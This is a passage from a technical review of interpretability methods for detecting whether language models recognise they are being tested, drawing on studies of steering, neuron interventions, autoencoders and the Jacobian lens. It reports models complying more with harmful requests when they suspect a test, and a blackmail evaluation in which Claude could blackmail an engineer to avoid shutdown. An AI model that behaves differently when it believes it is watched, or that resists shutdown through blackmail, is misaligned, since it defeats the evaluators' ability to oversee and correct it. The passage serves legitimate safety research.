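Steering tests whether a signal is sufficient to cause a behaviour. If adding the signal makes a model refuse a request, the signal is enough to cause refusal, given everything else the model has computed. But the signal may never cause a refusal without steering. Suppose a network refuses whenever *c* exceeds 2, and no real prompt produces a *c* above 1. Steering with α = 3 would still make the network refuse nearly every time.

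Ablation shows whether the existing signal is necessary, since a model that needs it to refuse will stop refusing once *c* is set to 0. If the model still refuses, the signal may not affect refusal, or a redundant copy may have caused it, as in the toy network with two copies. Patching can show either necessity or sufficiency. Copying *c* from an ordinary message into a run on a test shows whether the model needed the test's own value to refuse. Copying *c* from the test into a run on an ordinary message shows whether that value is enough to make the model refuse there.

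Researchers often steer with a negative α to remove awareness, but this subtracts from the signal instead of ablating it. Suppose *c* is 1 in a model that has recognised a test and 0 in a model that never considered whether it was being tested. Subtracting 1 gives 0 and −1, so the second model, which was already unaware, moves into a state that normally means "this is real use".

### Controls for damage

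Any large disturbance can change what a model writes, so an intervention should be compared with an arbitrary one of the same size. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison by intervening on neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. A neuron is a single entry of an intermediate vector inside a layer, and it adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. The researchers fixed the activity of 30,000 neurons linked to remarks about tests and measured the effect on a test-detecting probe like those in the previous section. On prompts the model had not yet begun to reason about, this lowered the probe score by 1.98. Fixing 30,000 random neurons in the same layers lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the fall might not have depended on which neurons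 were chosen. On sentences that mentioned a test, fixing the chosen neurons lowered the score by 4.09, and fixing the random ones lowered it by 0.48.

Researchers also check whether the model can still do unrelated work. With 30,000 neurons fixed, QwQ-32B scored 67.3 percent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 66.0 percent before, and its scores in mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed. These checks used 100 questions per benchmark and two runs, so they could have missed a small loss. Stronger steering visibly damaged the model's output. When Feng and colleagues steered all 64 layers at once, the model wrote incoherent text.

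A random control can show that an effect depends on the chosen direction, but not that it depends on what the researcher thinks the direction means. In the 5,120 dimensions of QwQ-32B's residual stream, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.011 with any given direction, so it will hardly ever overlap much with the direction that makes a model refuse. A direction built from remarks about safety tests could easily overlap with it.

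### Changing test awareness in three reasoning models

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, asked whether recognising a test makes models more or less likely to carry out harmful requests. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful prompts. One prompt in each pair named a plausible website, and the other named an obviously invented one, such as "mockplatform.example". They ran these on QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Another language model picked out passages in the reasoning traces that expressed suspicion of a test, and others that dealt only with the task.

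Linear probes distinguished the two kinds of passage with 93 to 95 percent accuracy. For QwQ-32B, accuracy was about 95 percent when the probe averaged over the passage, but only 71 percent at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be the model's own words about testing. Still, this contrast has an advantage over most in the previous section. In many of the positive passages, the model is unsure whether it is being tested ("Perhaps the user is testing my compliance with such requests"), and the negative passages don't mention testing, so the resulting direction may be closer to whether the question has come up than to how the model answers it.

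Abdelnabi and Salem then edited the models' weights instead of their activations. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, *w* · *x*. They found the 800 neurons whose weights pointed most nearly along the probe's direction *m* and replaced *w* with *w* + α*m*, which turns the sum into

*w* · *x* + α(*m* · *x*).

A positive α makes these neurons respond more strongly to the signal already present, and a negative α makes them respond less. If the input has no component along *m*, the edit changes nothing. Steering, by contrast, adds the same vector whether or not the signal is present.

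The edits changed verbalized awareness as intended, but the judge's ratings showed no significant change in whether the models carried out the harmful requests. Abdelnabi and Salem suspected that long, partly compliant answers were hard to classify, so they wrote 150 more tasks with a simpler outcome. Each task was to forge something, such as an academic transcript, by filling in a tool call. One version named a real institution and the other an invented one, such as "Test University". Any non-empty tool call counted as compliance.

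| Model | Edit | Traces that suspect a test (original prompts) | Forgery tasks carried out, real names | Forgery tasks carried out, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None | 17.7% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| | Less awareness | 0.8% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| | More awareness | 57.9% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 22.9% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| | Less awareness | 6.2% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| | More awareness | 44.7% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
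| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| | Less awareness | 0.9% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| | More awareness | 27.9% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

Increasing awareness raised compliance in QwQ-32B and the distilled model, and reducing it lowered compliance. Perhaps a model that represents the situation as a test also represents it as harmless. The unedited models also complied more often when the institution was fictional, but this may not involve tests, since a forged transcript from a nonexistent university can do little harm.

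The results for Qwen3-32B are harder to explain. Reducing its awareness doubled its compliance with the real-name tasks, from which Abdelnabi and Salem infer that the model had been complying less because it recognised the test without saying so. If so, increasing its awareness should have lowered compliance, but compliance rose by two percentage points, or about three tasks. The edit that reduced awareness may instead have impaired the model's caution. Its coefficients reached 0.35 in size, compared with 0.07 for increasing awareness, and a model that had stopped weighing requests but could still fill in a tool call would have counted as compliant. A random edit of the same 800 neurons, with the larger coefficient, would help to test this explanation.

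Another possible explanation is that the direction partly represents refusal. In the probe's training data, QwQ-32B had carried out 16.4 percent of the tasks behind the "aware" passages and 38.8 percent of those behind the "unaware" ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern. An overlap with refusal could explain why subtracting the direction made Qwen3-32B more compliant, but not why adding it made all three models more compliant, since adding a refusal signal should have made them less compliant.

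### Separating recognition from refusal

Feng and colleagues designed their study around this kind of overlap. They first steered QwQ-32B away from "evaluation" in six layers, using 16 pairs of prompts much like those of Heidari and colleagues. They then tried to find the neurons behind remarks about tests. In reasoning traces with such a remark, they compared each neuron's activity in the sentence mentioning a test with its activity in the rest of the trace, and ranked all 1.77 million neurons by the size of the difference. Finally, they fixed the highest-ranked neurons at their average activity outside those sentences.

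The study measured refusals and verbalized awareness on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require tools, and SorryBench, a set of harmful requests. The table compares steering with the neuron interventions that had a similar effect on refusal.

| Benchmark | Intervention | Refusal rate | Traces that suspect a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | None | 0.310 | 0.140 |
| | Steering | 0.231 | 0.110 |
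| | 10,000 neurons fixed | 0.223 | 0.015 |
| SorryBench | None | 0.594 | 0.092 |
| | Steering | 0.517 | 0.035 |
| | 20,000 neurons fixed | 0.504 | 0.000 |

On AgentHarm, steering clearly reduced refusals, but its effect on remarks about tests was small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.073). These remarks were the only measure of recognition in this comparison, and they were almost as common as before, so the drop in refusals does not show that the model stopped believing it was being tested. Fixing neurons separated the two outcomes better. When Feng and colleagues fixed 1,000 neurons, remarks about tests became much rarer while refusals stayed close to their original level, though refusals fell as more neurons were fixed.

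Feng and colleagues then tested two explanations for this fall. The model might refuse because it has written "this may be a test", in which case removing the sentence removes the refusal, or the neurons might push the residual stream directly towards refusal. To separate these, they estimated a refusal direction in each layer from the difference between prompts the model refused and prompts it answered. They fixed the same neurons again but restored the part of each layer's output along this direction. On SorryBench, fixing 10,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 0.597 to 0.540. Restoring the refusal component raised it to 0.573, so that component accounted for 57 percent of the fall.

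Only 4 percent of the fall came from traces that had originally mentioned a test. These made up 108 of the 1,320 original traces, and the intervention reduced their refusals by a net of about three. The mention itself seems to have mattered very little. The remaining 39 percent came from traces that had never mentioned a test, where the cause could be unverbalized recognition or some other internal change. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 16 to 62 percent for this last share.

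Even the 57 percent is hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues distinguish the push towards refusal from an effect of evaluation awareness. But if recognising a test activates the neurons, and their activity makes the model refuse, then the push is how recognition would cause a refusal. It is a separate effect only if the same neurons also activate for other reasons, such as harmful content. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to know what activates them in traces that never mention a test.

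The intervention may also have removed words about testing more than it removed recognition of tests. Feng and colleagues checked which words 20 of the most strongly associated neurons promote, and nine mainly promoted words such as "test" and "testing". With 30,000 neurons fixed, the share of AgentHarm traces containing "test" fell from 14.1 to 0.2 percent. A model that can no longer write the word may still take the situation for a test. The probe score measured before any reasoning also fell, which suggests that something besides vocabulary changed. However, that probe comes from the same collection of test and real-use prompts that word counts alone can separate almost perfectly, so it may measure format.

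#### Opposite effects in the same model

The two studies suppressed awareness in QwQ-32B and found opposite effects. The model carried out fewer harmful tasks in Abdelnabi and Salem's study, but refused less often in the study by Feng and colleagues.

The difference might come from the tasks. A model that recognises "Test University" as invented may conclude that the forgery is harmless, while one that suspects a check of its safety rules may conclude that it should refuse. Both are reasonable responses to "I am being tested", so the conflicting results don't show that either study failed to change the model's awareness. The difference could also come from the studies' different directions or measures of compliance.

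### Directions with other meanings

Comparing a direction with one that has a different meaning is a stricter test of specificity than comparing it with a random one. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* includes such a comparison for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The directions came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One group of features concerned scheming, such as worries about being caught or about protecting the model's goals, and another concerned sycophancy, such as what evaluators want and how they will rate an answer.

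To measure awareness, the study gave the model programming tasks next to paragraphs written in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user. The system prompt told it to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, if it suspected an evaluation. Steering with sycophancy features raised measured awareness about as much as steering with scheming features did. So a rise in measured awareness after steering with a "scheming" direction is poor evidence that scheming in particular makes a model alert to tests.

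The measure itself may be part of the reason. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of answers with type hints that followed a researcher's paragraph) and recall (the share of researcher's paragraphs that led to type hints):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Half of the prompts had a researcher's paragraph, so a model that added type hints to every answer would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing the styles. If the unsteered model seldom used type hints, any feature that made it use them more often could raise its F1. An AUROC based on how likely the model is to add type hints would avoid this problem because it would stay at 0.5 for a model that ignored the style.

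Before the steering begins, the instruction also mentions the possibility of a test, so the experiment can show what influences the model's verdict but not what makes it consider the question.

### Signals that can be decoded but do not control the output

Two studies on other subjects show how far decodability and causal use can diverge when researchers measure both.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave language models sequences of symbols from *hidden Markov models*. In such a process, a hidden state changes at random and produces one visible symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep track of how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. Dai and colleagues call these probabilities the belief. They trained linear probes to read it from Qwen-3-1.7B, then patched activations at one position with information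 from a second sequence to see whether the model's prediction would change accordingly. They used three patches:

1. Replace the whole activation vector.
2. Replace only its main directions of variation, from which the probe reads.
3. Make the smallest change that causes the probe to report the second sequence's belief.

In one setting, hidden states changed slowly and symbols were unreliable, so the model had to combine evidence over many steps. The probe could already read the belief well in the first three layers, but the prediction did not depend on that early signal. None of the three patches worked in those layers, not even replacing the whole vector, while all three worked in later layers. Later layers could have recomputed the belief after an early patch, because the earlier positions still contained the original symbols.

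A model can also use information in one setting but not in another, as Harding's task-dependent definition allows. The model's activations always carried statistics about which symbol tends to follow which. Patching these statistics had almost no effect when prediction required a longer history, but when the latest symbol was enough, it redirected the prediction nearly as well as patching the belief did.

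The clearest case is a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B. A probe could read the belief accurately, but even replacing the whole vector did not produce the prediction that the second sequence's belief implied. The model was also poor at the task, so the likely reason is that its predictions never followed the belief.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the finding that people who gamble tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper and less after they have settled it. They used 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled to compute a direction in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The direction also separated settled from unsettled outcomes in new prompts, including some written by a different language model.

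They then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. The median change was zero for both choices at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered the other way. If the direction controlled the wager, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. The strength of the signal didn't predict the model's choices either. Within matched pairs, its correlation was 0.07 with the wager and 0.00 with the risk level.

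This could still be a failure of the method. As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was settled, and steered it again with a nearly identical direction. Steering towards "settled" raised "settled" answers from 14.0 to 19.8 percent, and steering the other way lowered them to 12.0 percent. If steering hardly changes the model's answer about what the direction encodes, its failure to change a wager is weak evidence that the model ignores the signal. They also had to exclude many responses because only about 480 of the 648 prompts gave usable pairs of answers at each steering strength.

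When asked directly, without steering, Gemma classified only 52 percent of the outcomes correctly, about as well as guessing. So for these prompts, "this outcome is settled" meets the decodability definition but fails or nearly fails the question-answering definition.

### Causal features and new prompts

An evaluator has reason to check whether the decoded signal drives behaviour, because a by-product that accompanies test recognition on one set of prompts may not accompany it on the next, as happened with the probes that followed benchmark format. A probe that read a by-product would still be useful if it correctly identified the tests that the model recognised as tests.

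In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether causal features predict behaviour more reliably when prompts change. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, first on familiar prompts and then in ten altered settings, such as prompts with typing errors, in another language or with distracting text. One task was to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. Earlier work had found internal variables for whether the price was above the lower bound and whether it was below the upper one.

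Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the model has computed such a variable on a new prompt. It copies the variable's state from the new prompt into runs on several prompts that the model is known to solve, then checks whether the answers change as the variable's value implies. If they do, regardless of what else those prompts contain, the model has probably computed the variable properly and will probably answer the new prompt correctly.

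On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.955, and counterfactual simulation reached 0.907. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, the ordinary probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average AUROC across all ten by 13.84 percent over earlier methods.

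A probe trained on the causal variables themselves reached only 0.693 after the currency change, so most of the advantage there came from testing the effect of transplanting the state rather than from locating the variables. Some features in early layers strongly influenced the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

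To apply this method to evaluation awareness, researchers would need to know in advance how recognising a test changes a particular answer. They could then copy the supposed recognition state from a new prompt into runs on other prompts and check for that change. Price comparison has a clear rule for the right answer, but there is no agreed rule for how recognising a test changes an answer.

### What interventions leave undecided

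The causal-use definition requires the output to change in the way the state's meaning predicts. This is easy to check for grammatical number, but "I am being tested" predicts no particular change on its own. Depending on its goals, a model might refuse more, comply more, try harder or do nothing differently. Researchers who accept any change as evidence can't distinguish awareness from damage caused by the intervention, but requiring a specific change may miss models that respond in another way.

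A negative result is ambiguous when a network may hold several copies of a signal, because the intervention could have missed some of them. In QwQ-32B, fixing 1,000 neurons left refusals almost unchanged, but fixing 10,000 reduced them. An experimenter who had stopped at 1,000 might have concluded that refusals didn't depend on these neurons. Larger interventions are more likely to reach every copy, but they also disturb more of the network. Fixing 30,000 random neurons, for example, affected the probe score.

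Positive results are ambiguous when an intervention creates a state that no prompt would produce. Setting ten thousand neurons to their averages keeps each one within its normal range, but they may never all be at their averages at once. Patching inserts values from one real run into a different run, so the combination may also be unnatural. Researchers can compare the altered activation with those from many ordinary prompts, and distrust an effect that appears only outside their range. They can also check whether stronger signals within that range already go with more refusals on otherwise similar prompts. If they do, it is more plausible that the model uses the signal when no one intervenes. Walsh and Barkett's comparison of matched pairs is a test of this kind, which avoids artificial states but can't establish causation.

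## Methods that translate activations into words

A researcher who trains a probe or builds a steering vector has to decide beforehand which proposition to look for. Newer methods turn activations into words. Two of them, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, can produce words about a test even when no one has asked about one. With activation oracles, a researcher asks questions about an activation in plain language. For all three, it is unclear how much of the output comes from the translation rather than the activation.

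### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to pass an activation through a piece of text. The work comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It has five steps:

1. Run the *target model*, which stays fixed, on a text and record the activation *h* at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
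2. Give the *verbalizer*, a copy of the target model, a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with *h* in place of one of the prompt's tokens. The verbalizer writes a short explanation, *z*.
3. Give *z* alone to the *reconstructor*, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer *h* came from. It computes a vector *AR*(*z*).
4. Measure the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two vectors: *L* = E ‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖².
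5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small one.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

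An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because a model doesn't normally receive middle-layer activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations. This stage alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, the verbalizer starts out imitating one model's guesses about another model's processing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

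The loss doesn't require the text to mean what it seems to mean, so the two copies could develop a private code. But paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

To measure unverbalized evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then graded the explanations, and a response counted as showing awareness if at least one of them referred to a test or benchmark.

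Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the main rates at which Claude showed signs of awareness that it was being tested. The rate was 16 percent of runs in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, though Claude never mentioned a test. It was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and below 1 percent in conversations from claude.ai users who had agreed to the use of their data.

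The rule of counting any one of 50 explanations makes these rates sensitive to small errors. If each explanation had the same independent chance *q* of a positive grade, the share of responses counted as aware would be

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰.

A *q* of only 0.35 percent, or about one explanation in 290, is enough to produce a share of 16 percent. The low rate for claude.ai shows that false alarms are rarer than this on ordinary conversations, but they may be more common on text that resembles a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations, which does not rule out an error rate of this size.

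The grader also counted two different kinds of remark as evidence of awareness. In the blackmail test, where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, one explanation contained the words "this is a safety evaluation context", which is close to "I am being tested". For SWE-bench, the grader accepted "Consistent with swebench task format", which only identifies the kind of problem. Donnelly and colleagues counted the two kinds of remark separately. If the student's biology question produced the explanation "MMLU-style question", the grader would presumably count her conversation as aware too.

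#### Changing how likely a test should seem

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model's belief about whether it is being tested can't be observed, so there is no ground truth to compare their measure with. Instead, they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they changed the model's circumstances.

In one check, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. After the rewrites, the rate of awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise. The rewrites also removed much of the benchmark format, so a verbalizer that only detected the format would have produced the same result.

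In another check, they steered the model with vectors built from a prompt stating that it was being tested. Adding these vectors raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting them lowered it. This shows that the verbalizer can detect test-related content in an activation. It is weaker evidence about what the model believes, because the vectors, like those of Heidari and colleagues, came from text about testing.

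The measure can also miss cases where the model writes that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than a count of such remarks by Claude. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens right next to such a remark did not mention a test. A rate of 20 percent therefore does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

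### What a fluent translation can add

Some claims in the explanations are invented. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. All of these results depend on checking claims against the input text, which cannot settle a claim such as "the model suspects a test".

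Training does not reliably remove such claims, because the loss depends on an explanation only through *AR*(*z*). If a sentence does not affect the reconstruction, including it does not raise the loss. An unwarranted sentence may even lower the loss. For example, if an activation encodes a formal question with four lettered options, "This looks like an evaluation" could improve the reconstruction by briefly conveying that format, even if the target model had not inferred that it was being tested.

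An explanation can also score well without mentioning the test. If the signal for "I am being tested" accounted for 1 percent of the variance, omitting it would lower the score by at most 0.01, for example from 0.70 to 0.69. An explanation that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't detected one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer could draw inferences beyond what the activation encodes. They argue that this is less of a danger than with a follow-up question to the model, because the verbalizer receives only one activation, whereas the model could reread the whole transcript and combine clues it had not combined before. But they describe this comparison as speculation, and the verbalizer may be able to infer a great deal from one activation because it is an entire language model, close to the unrestricted decoders in Pimentel and colleagues'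 argument.

Editing an explanation can test whether what it describes affects the model's output. Given the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabbed a carrot, Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on the rhyme.

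In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the result. Odd numbers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. This is harder to explain as an effect of vocabulary, because the steering changed which number the model chose instead of just making it write "penalty". The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Making a similar edit from "this is a test" to "this is real use", then measuring what the model did, would give better evidence about evaluation awareness than the rates of 16 and 26 percent.

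### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a copy of a model that answers questions about an activation inserted into it. For example, a researcher might insert an activation from the student's conversation and ask, "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the term to Karvonen and colleagues.

The copy learns from activations for which the answer is known. For instance, researchers record an activation from a conversation in which an instruction made the assistant talk about quantum mechanics, then train the copy to answer a question about how the assistant behaves. Karvonen and colleagues found that the copy answers better if it first learns to reconstruct text from the surrounding context. Nobody has certain labels for when a model recognises a test without saying so, so the copy has to generalise to that question from others.

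Asking a model whether it is being tested can add "I am being tested" to its awareness set. Asking an oracle instead avoids this, because the target model's activation already exists when the researcher asks. But the question still introduces the idea to the oracle, which may then give a plausible answer without drawing on the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw signs of this in oracles they trained themselves. Simple changes to a question's wording shifted scores by about 10 percent. When asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers consider an unprompted mention stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question. However, they used only one narrow dataset to train their oracles to answer questions, which probably made both problems worse, so other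 oracles may be more reliable.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, use a much simpler translator. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later:

1. Take an activation *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> in layer ℓ at token *t*. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its entries would change the final-layer vector at *t* and at every later token *t*′. These rates of change form a matrix, called the Jacobian.
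2. Average the matrix over token positions and over 1,000 prompts: *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E [∂*h*<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub>].
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>. This replaces all the later layers with their average linear effect.
4. Apply the model's usual last step, which rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> to give every token in the vocabulary a score: softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>)).
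5. List the tokens with the highest scores.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Averaging picks out tendencies that hold across many contexts. If a direction made "test" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect would be zero and the lens would miss it. Concepts without a single-token name are also hard to read, and the lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

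The lens uses a fixed matrix, which is far less able to make things up than a language model. Gurnee and colleagues list the risk of confabulation and the cost as drawbacks of autoencoders and oracles. But the lens produces only a list of words, so the reader has to infer how they relate. If "test" is on the list, the reader can't tell from it who is testing whom, or whether the model has accepted or rejected the idea.

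The word doesn't show whether the model has concluded that it is being tested, but this may be an advantage for measuring an awareness set. As symmetry requires, the word could appear both when the model has reached that conclusion and when it has ruled it out. But it could also appear when the model has only noticed that the student's question comes from a biology test.

### What models can report and reuse

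Gurnee and colleagues use the lens to argue that a small component of a model's activations holds what the model can report, reason with and pass to many different tasks, much like the workspace in global workspace theory. Each token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, the direction that makes the model more likely to say it. They call the vectors that can be built by adding up a few of these, usually no more than 25, the *J-space*. The small component is the J-space vector nearest to the activation, and it never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance.

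The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and replacing the soccer component with a rugby component made the model answer "Rugby". This is unsurprising, since they built the lens to find directions that make the model say particular words. The same directions also affect reasoning, which is more surprising. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction as the model processed the question about legs, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

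To test whether the J-space is special, they also obtained vectors for concepts without using the lens. They split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then made the exchange with each part separately:

| What they exchanged | New item among the five likeliest answers when naming a choice | New answer is the likeliest in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
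| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vectors' variance in the naming task and roughly 10 to 15 percent in the two-step questions. The rest of each vector also had most of its effect through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, that remainder's success rate fell from 5 percent to zero in the naming task and from 28 to 6 percent in the two-step questions.

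The availability definition also requires that many kinds of computation can draw on the same state. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China" in the model's internal state on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 such question types, 76 of 192 exchanges produced the right new answer, and doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101. Exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

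#### Information that drives behaviour without being available

Some processing seems to bypass the J-space. In one set of tasks, the model read a Spanish passage and either named its language, named a famous author who wrote in that language, or continued the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in all three tasks, so a word can appear there without driving what the model is doing.

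In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of limited width and broke its own lines at about the right place. It must have used some information about line length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. A language model could similarly adapt to tests, as Volkswagen's software did, without any words about tests appearing in the lens.

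A question can also add something to an awareness set. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage that called for an adjective next. When they first asked it to predict the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When they first asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Asking a model about testing before giving it a task would probably have a similar effect.

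Anthropic invited outside comments on the study. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory that inspired it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, during which the study was still changing, partly in response to their queries. The question in their title is about consciousness, which goes beyond the availability of information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and they concede that a transformer lacks the recurrent loops through which the brain is thought to broadcast information.

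### Reports of inserted concepts

In the naming experiment, the model may have said a word only because its activations made that word more likely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used a harder task. Lindsey told Claude models that he might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. He made the vector for each word by recording the activation after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before it named the concept.

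With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. The vectors did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement. Random vectors worked less well, and only at greater strength. The model detected 9 of 100. Explaining the experiment to the model also helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model's answers suggested that it had recognised an inserted concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

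Noticing a vector inserted from outside is different from noticing a state that the network produced itself. Lindsey recognises that a mechanism that responds to abnormal activity could explain the successes. Such a mechanism might not respond when a model registers a test while reading a prompt normally.

Another of his experiments avoids part of this problem. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also inserted the "bread" vector into the activations before the reply, the model more often said the word was intentional. Inserting the vector only during the later question did not have this effect. The answer therefore depended on a state from before the question, which is what the availability definition requires of a report. The model also made up reasons for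 choosing the word, so an answer can draw on an earlier state and still be partly invented.

Suppose a model's reports about recognising a test were as reliable as its reports of inserted concepts, detecting a state 20 percent of the time with no false alarms. An evaluator who thought it equally likely that the state was present or absent would then learn little from a denial. The probability that it was present would fall from 50 percent to

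0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44 percent.

### Is "I am being tested" available?

Gurnee and colleagues examined this proposition most directly in a version of the blackmail test. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" among other words. They removed the lens directions for 28 such words and word fragments from the middle layers, then ran each of six prompts 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs.

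The drop in remarks partly follows from the method, which removes directions because they make the model say words like "fake". The blackmail attempts do not follow in the same way, and they suggest that the removed content had helped restrain the model. However, the model still declined in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Removing 28 unrelated word directions would help show whether the change came from removing these particular directions or from disturbing the model in general.

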